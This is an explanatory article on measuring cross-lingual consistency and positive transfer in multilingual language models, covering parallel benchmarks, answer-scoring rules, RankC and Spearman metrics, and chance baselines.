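# Cross-lingual consistency and positive transfer from English as measures of multilingual language models

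## Testing a model with the same questions in many languages

Cross-lingual consistency and positive transfer are measures that compare a multilingual language model's answers to the same questions in different languages. A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a multilingual one can do this in many languages. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in two languages. Positive transfer from English is the share of the questions it answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in another language. Researchers compute both from parallel benchmarks, which are tests with the same questions and answer options translated into different languages.

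One item from such a test has a short passage explaining that most insects can fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide. The model must then choose what this ability increases from four options: food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. When given the item once in English and once in Swahili, the model may pick hiding spaces, the correct answer, in both languages or in only one. If it is wrong in both, it may pick flight speed twice, or flight speed in English and food supply in Swahili.

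Accuracy per language, the usual way to report a multilingual test, loses nearly all of this. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in English and 60 right in Swahili. Every row of this table, with invented figures, fits that result:

| Model | Both right | Only English right | Only Swahili right | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
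| B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 36 | 24 | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Positive transfer from English is 100% for A and B, 60% for C and 33% for D. A and B differ only in consistency, because A picks the same option in both languages on every question and B does so on 60 of them. C is roughly the result expected if success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, since 60% of the 60 English successes is 36.

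Published scores also don't show how often a model gets the same questions right in two languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 84.6% in French and 80.9% in Bengali at its highest reasoning setting. With those scores, the model could have answered anywhere from 65.5% to 80.9% of the questions correctly in both languages, so positive transfer from French to Bengali could be as low as 77% or as high as 96%. Calculating the exact figure requires the model's answers to individual questions.

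### Three benchmarks

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) computed both measures on three parallel benchmarks: Belebele in 122 language variants, mMMLU in 15 languages and mHellaSwag in 10. All three offer four options per question, but their tasks differ considerably, and a shared correct answer means something different on each.

The insect question comes from Belebele, a reading comprehension test introduced in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Its 488 short passages come from a collection for testing translation software, which already included human translations. The English originals came from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage. Annotators wrote 900 questions in English, and people fluent in English and the target language translated them without machine help. The test has 122 variants covering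 115 languages, because some languages appear in two scripts (Hindi in its own script and in Latin letters, for instance).

Much of the work went into blocking shortcuts. In the last round, the team removed about 20% of the questions because simple word-matching features gave away the answer. A crude classifier that looks only at which words occur then scored 28% on the final set, barely above guessing. Four of the researchers took a blind test of about 30 English questions each and averaged 97.6%. The translators also had to match each question's wording to its passage. If the Hungarian passage used "Jesus" where a Hungarian might expect "Jézus", the question had to use "Jesus" too. Since the passage contains all the information needed to answer, a model that fails only in Swahili probably failed to understand the Swahili rather than lacked a fact.

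A wrong answer on mMMLU may well be due to a missing fact. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the English original, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects at levels from elementary to professional. Many questions come from practice material for real exams, such as the licensing exams for American doctors and psychologists. A question of this type might ask which organ produces insulin and offer the liver, the pancreas, the spleen and the kidney, with no passage to consult. If a model answers correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili, the score alone can't show whether it misread the Swahili or understood it but failed to retrieve what it retrieves in English.

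The third benchmark, mHellaSwag, asks for the most likely continuation of a scene. In one item, a woman has a bucket and a dog that keeps running away from its bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again; in one of the wrong endings, she uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took the scenes from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and used a language model to generate many wrong endings. The researchers repeatedly trained classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, then replaced the generated endings in the rest that the classifiers caught easily, until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers removed any "wrong" endings that sounded realistic. People score 95.6% on the finished benchmark.

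For the *Evaluation Framework for Multilingual Large Language Models* (2023), a University of Oregon group (nlp-uoregon) used ChatGPT to translate HellaSwag, MMLU and a set of school science questions into other languages. It is hard to know whether a HellaSwag ending that is slightly absurd in English stays slightly absurd after machine translation. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, offers some reassurance because neither of the two models it covers did worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. But its questions test reading and mathematics, where clumsy phrasing matters less than when the task is to judge how natural an ending sounds.

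### Which MMLU?

Several groups have translated MMLU and given their versions nearly identical names. Lim and colleagues use the name mMMLU for OpenAI's MMMLU, a professional human translation into 14 languages, with the English original as the fifteenth. The older m-MMLU is the Oregon group's version. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) report in *MEXA* that the model GPT-3.5-turbo translated it and that it covers 31 languages, to which others later added Icelandic and Norwegian.

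OpenAI had also made an earlier set with Azure Translate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that these translations sometimes lose subtle information. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) made another set with the translation service DeepL.

| Name | Translator | Languages besides English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMMLU, also written mMMLU | Professional human translators, for OpenAI | 14 |
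| m-MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | 31, later 33 |
| EU20-MMLU | DeepL | 20, all European |

New versions of MMLU are still appearing. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a project in which master's students of translation adapt it to 11 European languages. "Multilingual MMLU" scores from two papers may therefore be based on different wordings of the same questions, and translation errors or culture-bound questions can affect one version more than another.

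### Reading an answer from a model

A language model outputs probabilities over tokens, so the tester needs a rule to turn these into a choice among four options. Three rules are common.

In the simplest scoring method, the prompt lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else when answering freely. Lim and colleagues score all three benchmarks this way. The method takes little compute and produces a full ranking of the options, which some consistency measures need.

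A second rule ignores the letters and asks how probable the text of each option is after the question. For an option made up of tokens w₁ to w_T, a typical score is the average log-probability

(1/T) · Σ log p(w_t | question, w₁ … w_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all T tokens. Dividing by T matters because every extra token lowers the total, so without it long options would lose to short ones. The correction matters across languages too, since some languages need many more tokens for the same content. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions this as the reason for putting three worked examples in its prompts instead of the usual five.

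The third rule lets the model write a reply and has a program search it for the answer. This is the natural choice for models that reason in writing before answering, but it makes the score depend on following instructions as well as on knowing the answer. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's program stripped out formatting and looked for translations of the word "Answer" in the language of the prompt. When Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the instructions for Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, accuracy fell below the guessing rate in around 25 languages. Results that low suggest that the program could not use the replies, or that the model did not understand the instructions, more than they suggest poor reading ability.

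Each question has four options, so the guessing rate is 25%. Guessing also keeps both measures above zero. A model that guesses at random in English and in Swahili will pick the same option on about a quarter of the questions, and about a quarter of its correct English answers will also be correct in Swahili.

### Why English is the reference

Either measure works for any pair of languages, and researchers often average over all pairs. English is still the usual point of comparison, partly because all three benchmarks were written in English and then translated into the other languages.

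The other reason is training data. Kargaran and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers disclosed that 89.7% of its training text was English, while German, the next most common identified language, made up 0.17%. They call a model "English-centric" when most of its training text is English, and they include most leading models of the time in this group. This imbalance can greatly affect scores. On Belebele, the largest Llama 2 model scored 90.9% in English and averaged 47.7% in the other language variants. English is therefore the obvious place to look for any knowledge a model could share between languages.

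Researchers group languages by how much training text exists for them. Thellmann and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is about 45% English. They call a language high-resource if its share is at least 1%, and medium-resource if its share is between 0.01% and 1%. Low-resource languages have less text than that, though the cutoff varies between authors. Lim and colleagues classify Swahili and Yoruba as low-resource.

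The amount of text in a language only loosely predicts a model's score in that language. Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, averaged 79% in English, 73% in Spanish and 66% in Estonian on the five translated tests of Thellmann and colleagues. It scored higher in Swedish (75%) than in Polish (70%), although Swedish makes up 0.63% of Common Crawl and Polish 1.68%. The researchers suggest that Swedish may benefit from being related to English and the other Germanic languages.

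### Two meanings of "transfer"

That suggestion uses "transfer" in a different sense from "positive transfer", which is a measure of overlap. The tester takes a finished model, lists the questions it gets right in English, and counts how many of them it also gets right in Swahili. This involves no further training and no comparison of the model before and after.

Training transfer is a change in performance in one language caused by training on data in another. Bandarkar and colleagues measured something close to it. They took XLM-R, an older kind of model trained on text in about 100 languages, added a new component for choosing among four options, and trained the whole model on reading comprehension questions in English only. Before that training, the new component could only guess, which would score about 25%. Afterwards the model scored 76.2% in English, 69.1% in Afrikaans, 33.2% in Bambara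 and 23.7% in Tibetan. Since every training question was in English, the model's skill at the task in Afrikaans must come partly from the English examples, which apparently did not help it in Tibetan.

Correct answers to the same question in two languages do not by themselves show that the model transferred knowledge from one language to the other. A model might learn from English web pages that the pancreas produces insulin, and learn it again from a Swahili health leaflet. It would then answer correctly in both languages and raise its positive transfer score, even though it had transferred nothing.

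## RankC: comparing how a model ranks answers in two languages

An early way to compare a model's knowledge across languages was to count the correct answers that two languages share. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, tested models on fill-in-the-blank facts such as "Punta Cana is located in _" in 23 languages. For pairs of languages they computed a ratio that later work calls COverlap:

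COverlap = (facts right in both languages) / (facts right in at least one)

For the four invented models in the previous section's table, COverlap is 100% for A and B, 43% for C (36 of 84) and 20% for D. COverlap is the same for English–Swahili and Swahili–English, whereas positive transfer depends on which language is the source and which is the target.

M-BERT, an early multilingual model from Google, had low overlap between languages in the facts it got right. The highest was 34%, between English and Dutch. Of the facts it got right in at least one language, half were right in only one, and only 3% were right in more than five. The answers to that 3% usually appeared in the question. One cause of the low overlap seems to be that the training text mentions some facts in one language but not another. Asked who develops the messaging service Tencent QQ, M-BERT answered "QQ" in English and,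 correctly, "Tencent" in Chinese.

Still, a COverlap of 34% is well above what we would expect if successes in the two languages were unrelated. M-BERT answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly even in well-resourced languages, and with 15% accuracy in each language, unrelated successes would give a COverlap of only 8%.

The ratio has two faults. The first is that it leaves out shared wrong answers, which is why models A and B both get 100%. Jiang and colleagues noticed that M-BERT, when queried in Spanish, gave the flute as most musicians' instrument. If it did the same in French, the two languages would agree, but COverlap would not rise.

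The other fault is that Jiang and colleagues compared each pair of languages on the facts available in both, so each pair had its own set of questions. Many people and places in X-FACTR have no recorded name in the smaller languages. English has about 26,800 facts whose answers are longer than one token, and Yoruba has 3,700. A difference between two pairs' ratios may therefore come from the questions instead of the languages.

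COverlap is still used, for example in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which applies it to 1,197 facts available in all 12 languages it studies. This avoids unequal question sets, but COverlap still doesn't count shared wrong answers as consistent.

### One set of questions for all languages

In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) made the first systematic study of whether models give the same factual answers in different languages. They built a balanced dataset, BMLAMA, from X-FACTR and a similar 53-language test called mLAMA, keeping a question only if it and all its candidate answers exist in every language. One version has 6,792 questions in 17 languages and the other has 3,070 in 53.

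A typical question is "Steve Jobs worked for _", with the candidates Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. Questions have just under ten candidates on average. The researchers put each candidate into the blank and ranked them in each language by average log-probability per token.

### The formula

RankC compares the two rankings from the top down. For a question with N candidates, it uses

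P@j = (number of candidates in the top j of both rankings) / j

w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

question score = w₁ · P@1 + w₂ · P@2 + … + w_N · P@N

and RankC is the average of the question scores. Each weight is 1/e, or about 37%, of the one before it, so the top of the ranking counts for most of the score.

Take the question about which organ produces insulin. Suppose a model ranks the options pancreas, liver, kidney, spleen in English and pancreas, spleen, kidney, liver in Swahili:

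| j | Shared among the top j | P@j | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | pancreas | 1 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| 2 | pancreas | 1/2 | 0.237 | 0.118 |
| 3 | pancreas, kidney | 2/3 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| 4 | all four | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The question scores 0.85. If the Swahili ranking were instead liver, pancreas, kidney, spleen, with only the top two swapped, P@1 would drop to 0, the other three values would be 1, and the score would be 0.36.

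These are the two extremes. With four options, a question scores at least 0.85 if the first choices match and at most 0.36 if they differ. RankC on a four-option test is therefore mostly top-1 agreement (the share of questions with the same first choice) on a different scale. The lower ranks still have some effect, so a model with the same first choice on 60% of questions could have a RankC from 0.55 to 0.74.

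RankC compares rankings instead of probabilities because the scale of a model's probabilities can differ between languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and 0.13 after the same words in German. Lim and colleagues also compare rankings, but they use Spearman's correlation, which gives no extra weight to the top ranks and averages zero for random rankings.

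RankC only works with a fixed list of candidate answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to measure how similar the replies to open-ended questions were in meaning.

### What random rankings score

RankC runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings don't score 0. Suppose a model ranks the candidates at random in both languages. Each candidate in the English top j then has a j/N chance of also being in the Swahili top j, so the expected value of P@j is j/N. Averaging with the weights gives

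chance level = (w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 2 + … + w_N · N) / N

With four options this is (0.644 + 0.474 + 0.261 + 0.128) / 4, or about 0.38. It is 0.31 with five options and 0.16 with ten.

Qi and colleagues report an average RankC of 25% for BLOOM-3b, a 2022 open model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). With about ten candidates per question, chance would give about 16%, so the model scored 9 points above chance out of a possible 84. The score also means that the model's first choices in the two languages matched on at most about a third of the questions.

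Even those 9 points may not reflect shared facts. Seven of the ten candidates for Steve Jobs's employer are companies or broadcasters, and three are places. A model that had learned only that people work for organisations, and ranked the seven above the three but otherwise at random, would score about 0.23 on this question. Other questions offer candidates of a single kind, so the effect on the average is hard to estimate, but 0.16 is probably too low a baseline for a model that has learned none of the facts.

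A model can also favour one option regardless of the question. A model that always chose A would agree with itself perfectly across languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters. Kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where the expected agreement depends on how often the model gives each answer.

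Qi and colleagues suggest a different reference point, calling two languages highly consistent at a RankC of around 63%. They reason that w₁ is 0.63 with ten candidates, so a model whose first choices always match must score at least 63%. That is true, but the actual minimum is about 79%, because a shared first choice is also in both languages' top two, top three and so on. At a RankC of 63%, first choices could match on anywhere from 41% to 80% of questions.

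The chance level matters most when comparing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, who train models to raise RankC, report these scores with English before their training. The rescaled columns apply (RankC − chance) / (1 − chance):

| Model | MMMLU, 4 options | Rescaled | BMLAMA, about 10 | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 76% | 0.62 | 39% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 0.37 | 41% | 0.30 |

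Llama's raw scores differ by 20 points, but most of that gap disappears after rescaling. Qwen3's gap remains, so that model does seem to be more consistent on exam questions than on BMLAMA's facts.

### Consistency, accuracy and size

The 2023 study covered nine models available at the time. Two of them, XLM-R and mT5, learned by filling gaps in text. BLOOM and LLaMA learned by predicting the next token, as current chat models do, and BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM with further training on instructions. These are the averages on the 17-language version of BMLAMA:

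| Model | RankC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-560m | 23.1% | 21.1% |
| BLOOM-1.1b | 23.9% | 22.9% |
| BLOOM-1.7b | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| BLOOM-3b | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| BLOOM-7.1b | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| BLOOMZ-3b | 24.3% | 23.9% |
| LLaMA-7b | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| XLM-R large | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| mT5-large | 32.3% | 33.4% |

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to measure consistency independently of accuracy. Across three models, it identified seven high-consistency language pairs that COverlap had missed because accuracy was low in one of the languages. But across the nine models in the table, the two columns have a correlation of 0.98. Part of this correlation arises because two correct answers to the same question always match, so a score that includes correct answers probably can't be fully independent of accuracy.

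They also concluded that larger models know more facts but are not more consistent. From BLOOM-560m to BLOOM-3b, a roughly fivefold increase in size, RankC rose by only about 2 points. That gain is less negligible relative to chance, because the smaller model was only 7 points above chance and the larger one was 9. Accuracy did improve faster, rising by about 5 points over the same range.

BLOOM's consistency on BMLAMA did not generally improve with size, but results on newer models are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' results on BMLAMA, the average score with English rises from 39% for Gemma 3 4B to 42% for Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen2.5 makes the same gain from 7 to 14 billion parameters. On the four-option MMMLU, the larger Gemma scores 74% and the smaller 65%, while both Qwen2.5 models score 69%.

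The newer figure of 42% can't be compared directly with BLOOM-3b's 25%, because it covers only pairs that include English, while the older figure covers all pairs. BLOOM-3b scored 52% on one such English pair, English and Spanish.

### Shared vocabulary

Scores varied far more between language pairs than between sizes of BLOOM. English, French, Spanish and Catalan were relatively consistent with one another in all three main models (XLM-R, mT5 and BLOOM-3b). So were Russian and Ukrainian. More surprisingly, Vietnamese and Turkish, which are unrelated to the Western European languages but use the Latin alphabet, were also quite consistent with them.

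Qi and colleagues compared RankC with several kinds of similarity between languages. For vocabulary overlap, they split parallel texts into tokens with each model's own tokenizer, then divided the number of distinct tokens that two languages share by the number that appear in either. They did this on BMLAMA itself and on Flores-200, a separate collection of about 2,000 translated sentences. The correlations for the 53-language version were:

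| Similarity between the languages | BLOOM-3b | mT5-large | XLM-R large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared tokens in BMLAMA | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Shared tokens in Flores-200 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Language family | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Geography | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Sounds | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

They inferred that facts may spread between languages through tokens the languages have in common, rather than through a shared representation (an internal encoding the model uses regardless of language). For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian, even though this was its most consistent pair of languages. The Russian and Ukrainian versions of that question had few tokens in common.

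The strong correlation has other possible explanations. Languages that share many tokens usually share an alphabet, and often loanwords and news topics. BMLAMA's answers are mostly names, and "Microsoft" is the same string in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. A model that associates it with "Steve Jobs" may need very little of the surrounding text to rank it highly.

Later experiments support part of the claim. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models from scratch while controlling how many tokens the two languages shared. Models with shared tokens did better on two tests of transfer, judging whether one sentence follows from another and finding answers in a passage, so overlap does seem to help on at least those tasks. But shared tokens also led the models to place words with related meanings close together across languages, an effect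 much weaker in models with separate vocabularies. This effect doesn't seem especially shallow, and shared tokens may be one of the ways a model builds shared representations.

Qi and colleagues also speculated that larger vocabularies would reduce consistency, since two languages would then share fewer word pieces. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found the opposite. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of _", replaced the subject with its name in another language, and checked whether the model's top five completions changed. A relative of XLM-R with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens was a little more consistent than the original, which has 250,000. Their task mixes languages within a sentence, so it isn't a direct test of the BMLAMA result, but the finding suggests that a common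 script is not essential for consistency.

### Inserting facts in English

Correlations can't show whether two languages draw on the same stored fact. Changing the fact through one language and checking it in the other gives better evidence, and Qi and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They taught BLOOM-3b false statements in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, using ROME, a method that edits weights in the layers where a model appears to store a fact. They then compared the old and new answers in two languages with high RankC to English and two with low RankC. The names had the same tokens in every language, so differences in spelling could not explain the result.

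For the Steve Jobs example, this is how the new answer fared against the old one, as a share of their combined probability:

| Language | RankC with English | Microsoft before | Microsoft after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | – | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 52% | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Hungarian | 26% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Greek | 24% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

After each of the six edits, the new answer overtook the old one in Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek. It sometimes came close in those languages. For example, after an edit attributing an Intel processor design to Samsung, Samsung's share in Hungarian rose from 0.07 to 0.40.

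Six edits is a very small sample, and they involve only four subjects, all from the technology business. The shares also don't show that even the new answer became less probable in English in five of the six edits, according to the raw probabilities in the paper's appendix. For example, the edit from "Apple" to "Microsoft" cut the English probability of "Apple" from 0.41 to 0.0014, but it also cut that of "Microsoft" from 0.022 to 0.006. The effect that carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese was mostly the suppression of the old answer, which is not quite the same as learning a new fact.

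A simpler explanation for the split between the languages is that the edits may have spread to those the model handled well. BLOOM-3b's accuracy on BMLAMA was 41% in Spanish and 38% in Vietnamese, but 20% in Greek and 16% in Hungarian; guessing would give about 10%. Testing whether RankC helps predict the spread of edits beyond what accuracy already predicts would require languages with similar accuracy but different RankC scores.

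## Consistency and positive transfer on Belebele, mMMLU and mHellaSwag

Lim and colleagues report accuracy next to consistency and transfer, so readers can check how much agreement would result from accuracy alone. They tested six open models from 2024: Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion.

### Three scores for a pair of languages

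Consistency in this study is the Spearman correlation between a model's rankings of the answer options in two languages, with options ranked by the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical on every question and −1 if they are always reversed.

Positive and negative transfer use only the model's first choices. For a source language s and a target language t:

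tr+ = (questions right in both s and t) / (questions right in s)

tr− = (questions with the same wrong answer in s and t) / (questions wrong in s)

Lim and colleagues adapted positive transfer from *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024). Here, "negative transfer" counts only shared mistakes. The name is slightly confusing, because in machine learning it usually means that training on one task makes a model worse at another.

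Negative transfer can distinguish between models with the same positive transfer. In the first section's table of invented models, A and B both have a positive transfer of 100% from English. But A repeats every English mistake in Swahili, so its negative transfer is 100%, while B's is zero.

Together with accuracy in the source language, the two shares determine top-1 agreement:

top-1 agreement = accuracy in s × tr+ + (1 − accuracy in s) × tr−

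The study's main results are averages over all pairs of languages, while its later experiments cover transfer from English. The two measure very different things on Belebele, where the 122 language variants form 14,762 ordered pairs and English is the source in only 121. Most of the other pairs combine two languages that are rare in the training data. mHellaSwag has 10 languages, so English is the source in 9 of 90 pairs.

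*MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, reports average consistency both with English and across all language pairs, and the average with English is generally higher. English is usually the language a model handles best, so any pair that includes it has at least one language the model handles well.

### How the losing options affect consistency

With four options, the Spearman correlation for one question is

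ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 10,

where d is the difference between an option's ranks in the two languages. Lim and colleagues' score for a whole test is the average of these values. Pooling the ranks from all questions and computing a single correlation gives the same number, because every question contributes the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 once in each language and so has the same mean and spread.

Every option counts equally in this formula, including the ones the model rejects. The results can differ sharply from RankC, which gives 64% of its weight to the first rank:

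| English ranking | Swahili ranking | Same first choice? | Spearman | RankC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B C D | A B C D | yes | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| A B C D | A D C B | yes | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| A B C D | B A C D | no | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| A B C D | D C B A | no | −1.0 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the model gives the same answer in both languages and scores 0.2. In the third, it gives different answers and scores 0.8.

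A question can score from 0.2 to 1 if the model's first choice is the same in both languages, and from −1 to 0.8 if it differs. An average between 0.2 and 0.8 is therefore compatible with any rate of top-1 agreement. For example, a model with a consistency of 0.6 might give the same answer in both languages every time, or never. Such extremes are unlikely in practice, but they make it risky to read the score as a rate of matching answers.

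If the order of the losing options were random, the expected score would depend only on top-1 agreement:

expected consistency = 0.8 × top-1 agreement − 0.2

A model that got every question right in both languages would then score only 0.6. This could well happen with a confident model. If it gives the right option 97% of the probability, the other three split the remaining 3%, and their order depends on tiny differences.

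Lim and colleagues chose Spearman's correlation partly because it takes the relative order of the ranks into account, which helps in some cases. Suppose a model gives the pancreas 40% and the liver 38% in English, and the reverse in Swahili. Its answer changes although its probabilities have hardly moved, and a score of 0.8 describes that better than simply labelling the answers "different". Spearman is most informative when the leading options have similar probabilities, and least informative when one option is far more probable than the rest. Reporting top-1 agreement beside it would show which situation a given score reflects.

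### What unrelated answers would score

Spearman's correlation at least has a natural zero. Positive transfer doesn't, because a model can get a question right in two languages for unrelated reasons. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions:

| | Swahili right | Swahili wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English right | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| English wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

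Positive transfer from English to Swahili is 450/800, or 56%. The baseline for positive transfer is the model's accuracy in the target language, here 50%. If success in English were unrelated to success in Swahili, the model would still get half of those 800 questions right in Swahili, just as it gets half of all questions right.

The two accuracies also set limits. At most 500 questions can be right in both languages. At least 300 must be, since 800 and 500 add up to 300 more than the number of questions. Positive transfer from English must then lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, whatever the model does internally. In general, with accuracy a in the source and b in the target,

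max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ tr+ ≤ min(1, b / a)

The same answers give a positive transfer of 450/500, or 90%, from Swahili to English. This is higher than the 56% in the other direction, but the baseline is now 80% and the lowest possible value is 60%. In both directions, the score is exactly halfway between the baseline and the maximum.

The phi coefficient avoids this problem because it treats the two languages alike. It is the ordinary correlation between answering correctly in one language and answering correctly in the other, and it equals 0.25 for this table. It would be 0 if successes in the two languages were unrelated, and it could not exceed 0.5 with these accuracies.

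For the same phi, positive transfer exceeds its baseline by less when the source language is stronger. With a phi of 0.25 and a target accuracy of 50%, positive transfer is 6 points above its baseline when source accuracy is 80% and 12.5 points above it when source accuracy is 50%. English is usually the strongest source, so this arithmetic alone can make it look like a poor one.

*Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) corrects for chance by applying Fleiss's kappa to correctness, treating each language as a rater that marks every question right or wrong. For the invented test, kappa is 0.12, about half of phi. Fleiss's kappa assumes that all raters have the same success rate, so it counts the gap between 80% and 50% as disagreement.

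Other studies use the same ratio as COverlap. On *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, this ratio stays below 50% even for the best models. If a model is equally accurate in two languages, the ratio equals tr+ / (2 − tr+), so a positive transfer of 66% corresponds to a ratio of about 49%.

Negative transfer has a baseline too. To repeat an English mistake in Swahili by coincidence, a model must answer wrongly in Swahili and choose the same one of the three wrong options. If wrong answers are spread evenly across those options, the baseline is a third of the error rate in the target language, or 17% in the example.

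### Qwen 2.5 3B against its baselines

Averaging over all pairs makes these baselines easy to calculate. Every language is the target equally often, so the baseline for positive transfer is the model's mean accuracy, and the baseline for negative transfer is a third of its mean error rate. For the smallest Qwen model, Lim and colleagues' figures compare with them as follows:

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy (baseline for tr+) | tr+ | Baseline for tr− | tr− |
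| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belebele | 51.7% | 59.9% | 16.1% | 27.8% |
| mMMLU | 47.8% | 66.2% | 17.4% | 44.0% |
| mHellaSwag | 52.9% | 66.3% | 15.7% | 38.5% |

Most of the positive transfer would be expected even if the model's successes in different languages were unrelated. The model exceeds this baseline by 8 points on Belebele, 18 on mMMLU and 13 on mHellaSwag. Those gains are real, but a reader who saw only "59.9%" might wrongly conclude that three fifths of the model's knowledge carries over from one language to another.

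Negative transfer stands out more, at 1.7 times its baseline on Belebele and about 2.5 times on the other two tests. If the model were equally accurate in every language, these figures would mean that when it is wrong in both languages, it picks the same wrong option 49% of the time on Belebele, 64% on mMMLU and 62% on mHellaSwag. The rate would be 33% if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Accuracy does vary by language, so these are rough estimates, but the model's mistakes in different languages are clearly related.

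Under the same assumption, top-1 agreement is about 44% on Belebele, 55% on mMMLU and 53% on mHellaSwag. Unrelated answers would match on 32% to 35% of questions.

Positive transfer on Belebele and mMMLU is not directly comparable, because Belebele covers far more languages, and a wide range of accuracies limits how far positive transfer can rise above its baseline. The results therefore don't show that reading comprehension transfers less well than exam knowledge. Between two languages with 60% accuracy each, positive transfer can rise up to 40 points above its baseline. With accuracies of 85% and 35%, which have the same mean, it can rise by only 6 points in one direction and 15 in the other. A fair comparison would use the same languages for all three tests.

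### Questions that are easy in every language

A surplus over the baseline still doesn't establish that anything transferred between languages. Some questions are easier than others, often for reasons that hold in any language, such as when three of the options are implausible or the fact appears in many texts. A model that had learned each language separately would tend to succeed on the same easy questions in each of them.

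This effect can be large enough to account for the mMMLU result. Suppose a model finds 37% of the questions easy and gets each of them right 86% of the time, independently in each language, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy would be 48% and its positive transfer 66%, the same as Qwen's to the nearest point. Yet getting a particular easy question right in English would not make the model any more likely to get it right in Swahili.

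Random guessing would give this model a negative transfer of only 23%, against Qwen's 44%. But its guesses probably aren't random, because people who write exam questions choose wrong options that reflect common errors, and the wrong endings in HellaSwag are designed to be tempting. If one wrong option drew 60% of the answers on each hard question, and the other two 7.5% each, negative transfer would be 45%, with positive transfer unchanged.

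None of this shows that Qwen works this way. A shared store of facts and misconceptions could produce the same figures, and would itself make some questions easy or hard in every language.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by calculating positive transfer from one model's English answers and another model's Swahili answers, as if a single model had given both. In this comparison, nothing can pass from English to Swahili inside a model, so any surplus must come from the questions or from similarities in how the two models learned. If the phi coefficient were 0.30 between models and 0.35 within one model, most of the apparent transfer would have little to do with that model's sharing between languages.

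Ideally, the second model would be trained only on Swahili text. Some of a multilingual model's Swahili answers may come from its English training, so comparing two multilingual models removes some genuine transfer along with the shared difficulty. But strong Swahili-only models are rare because there is so little Swahili text.

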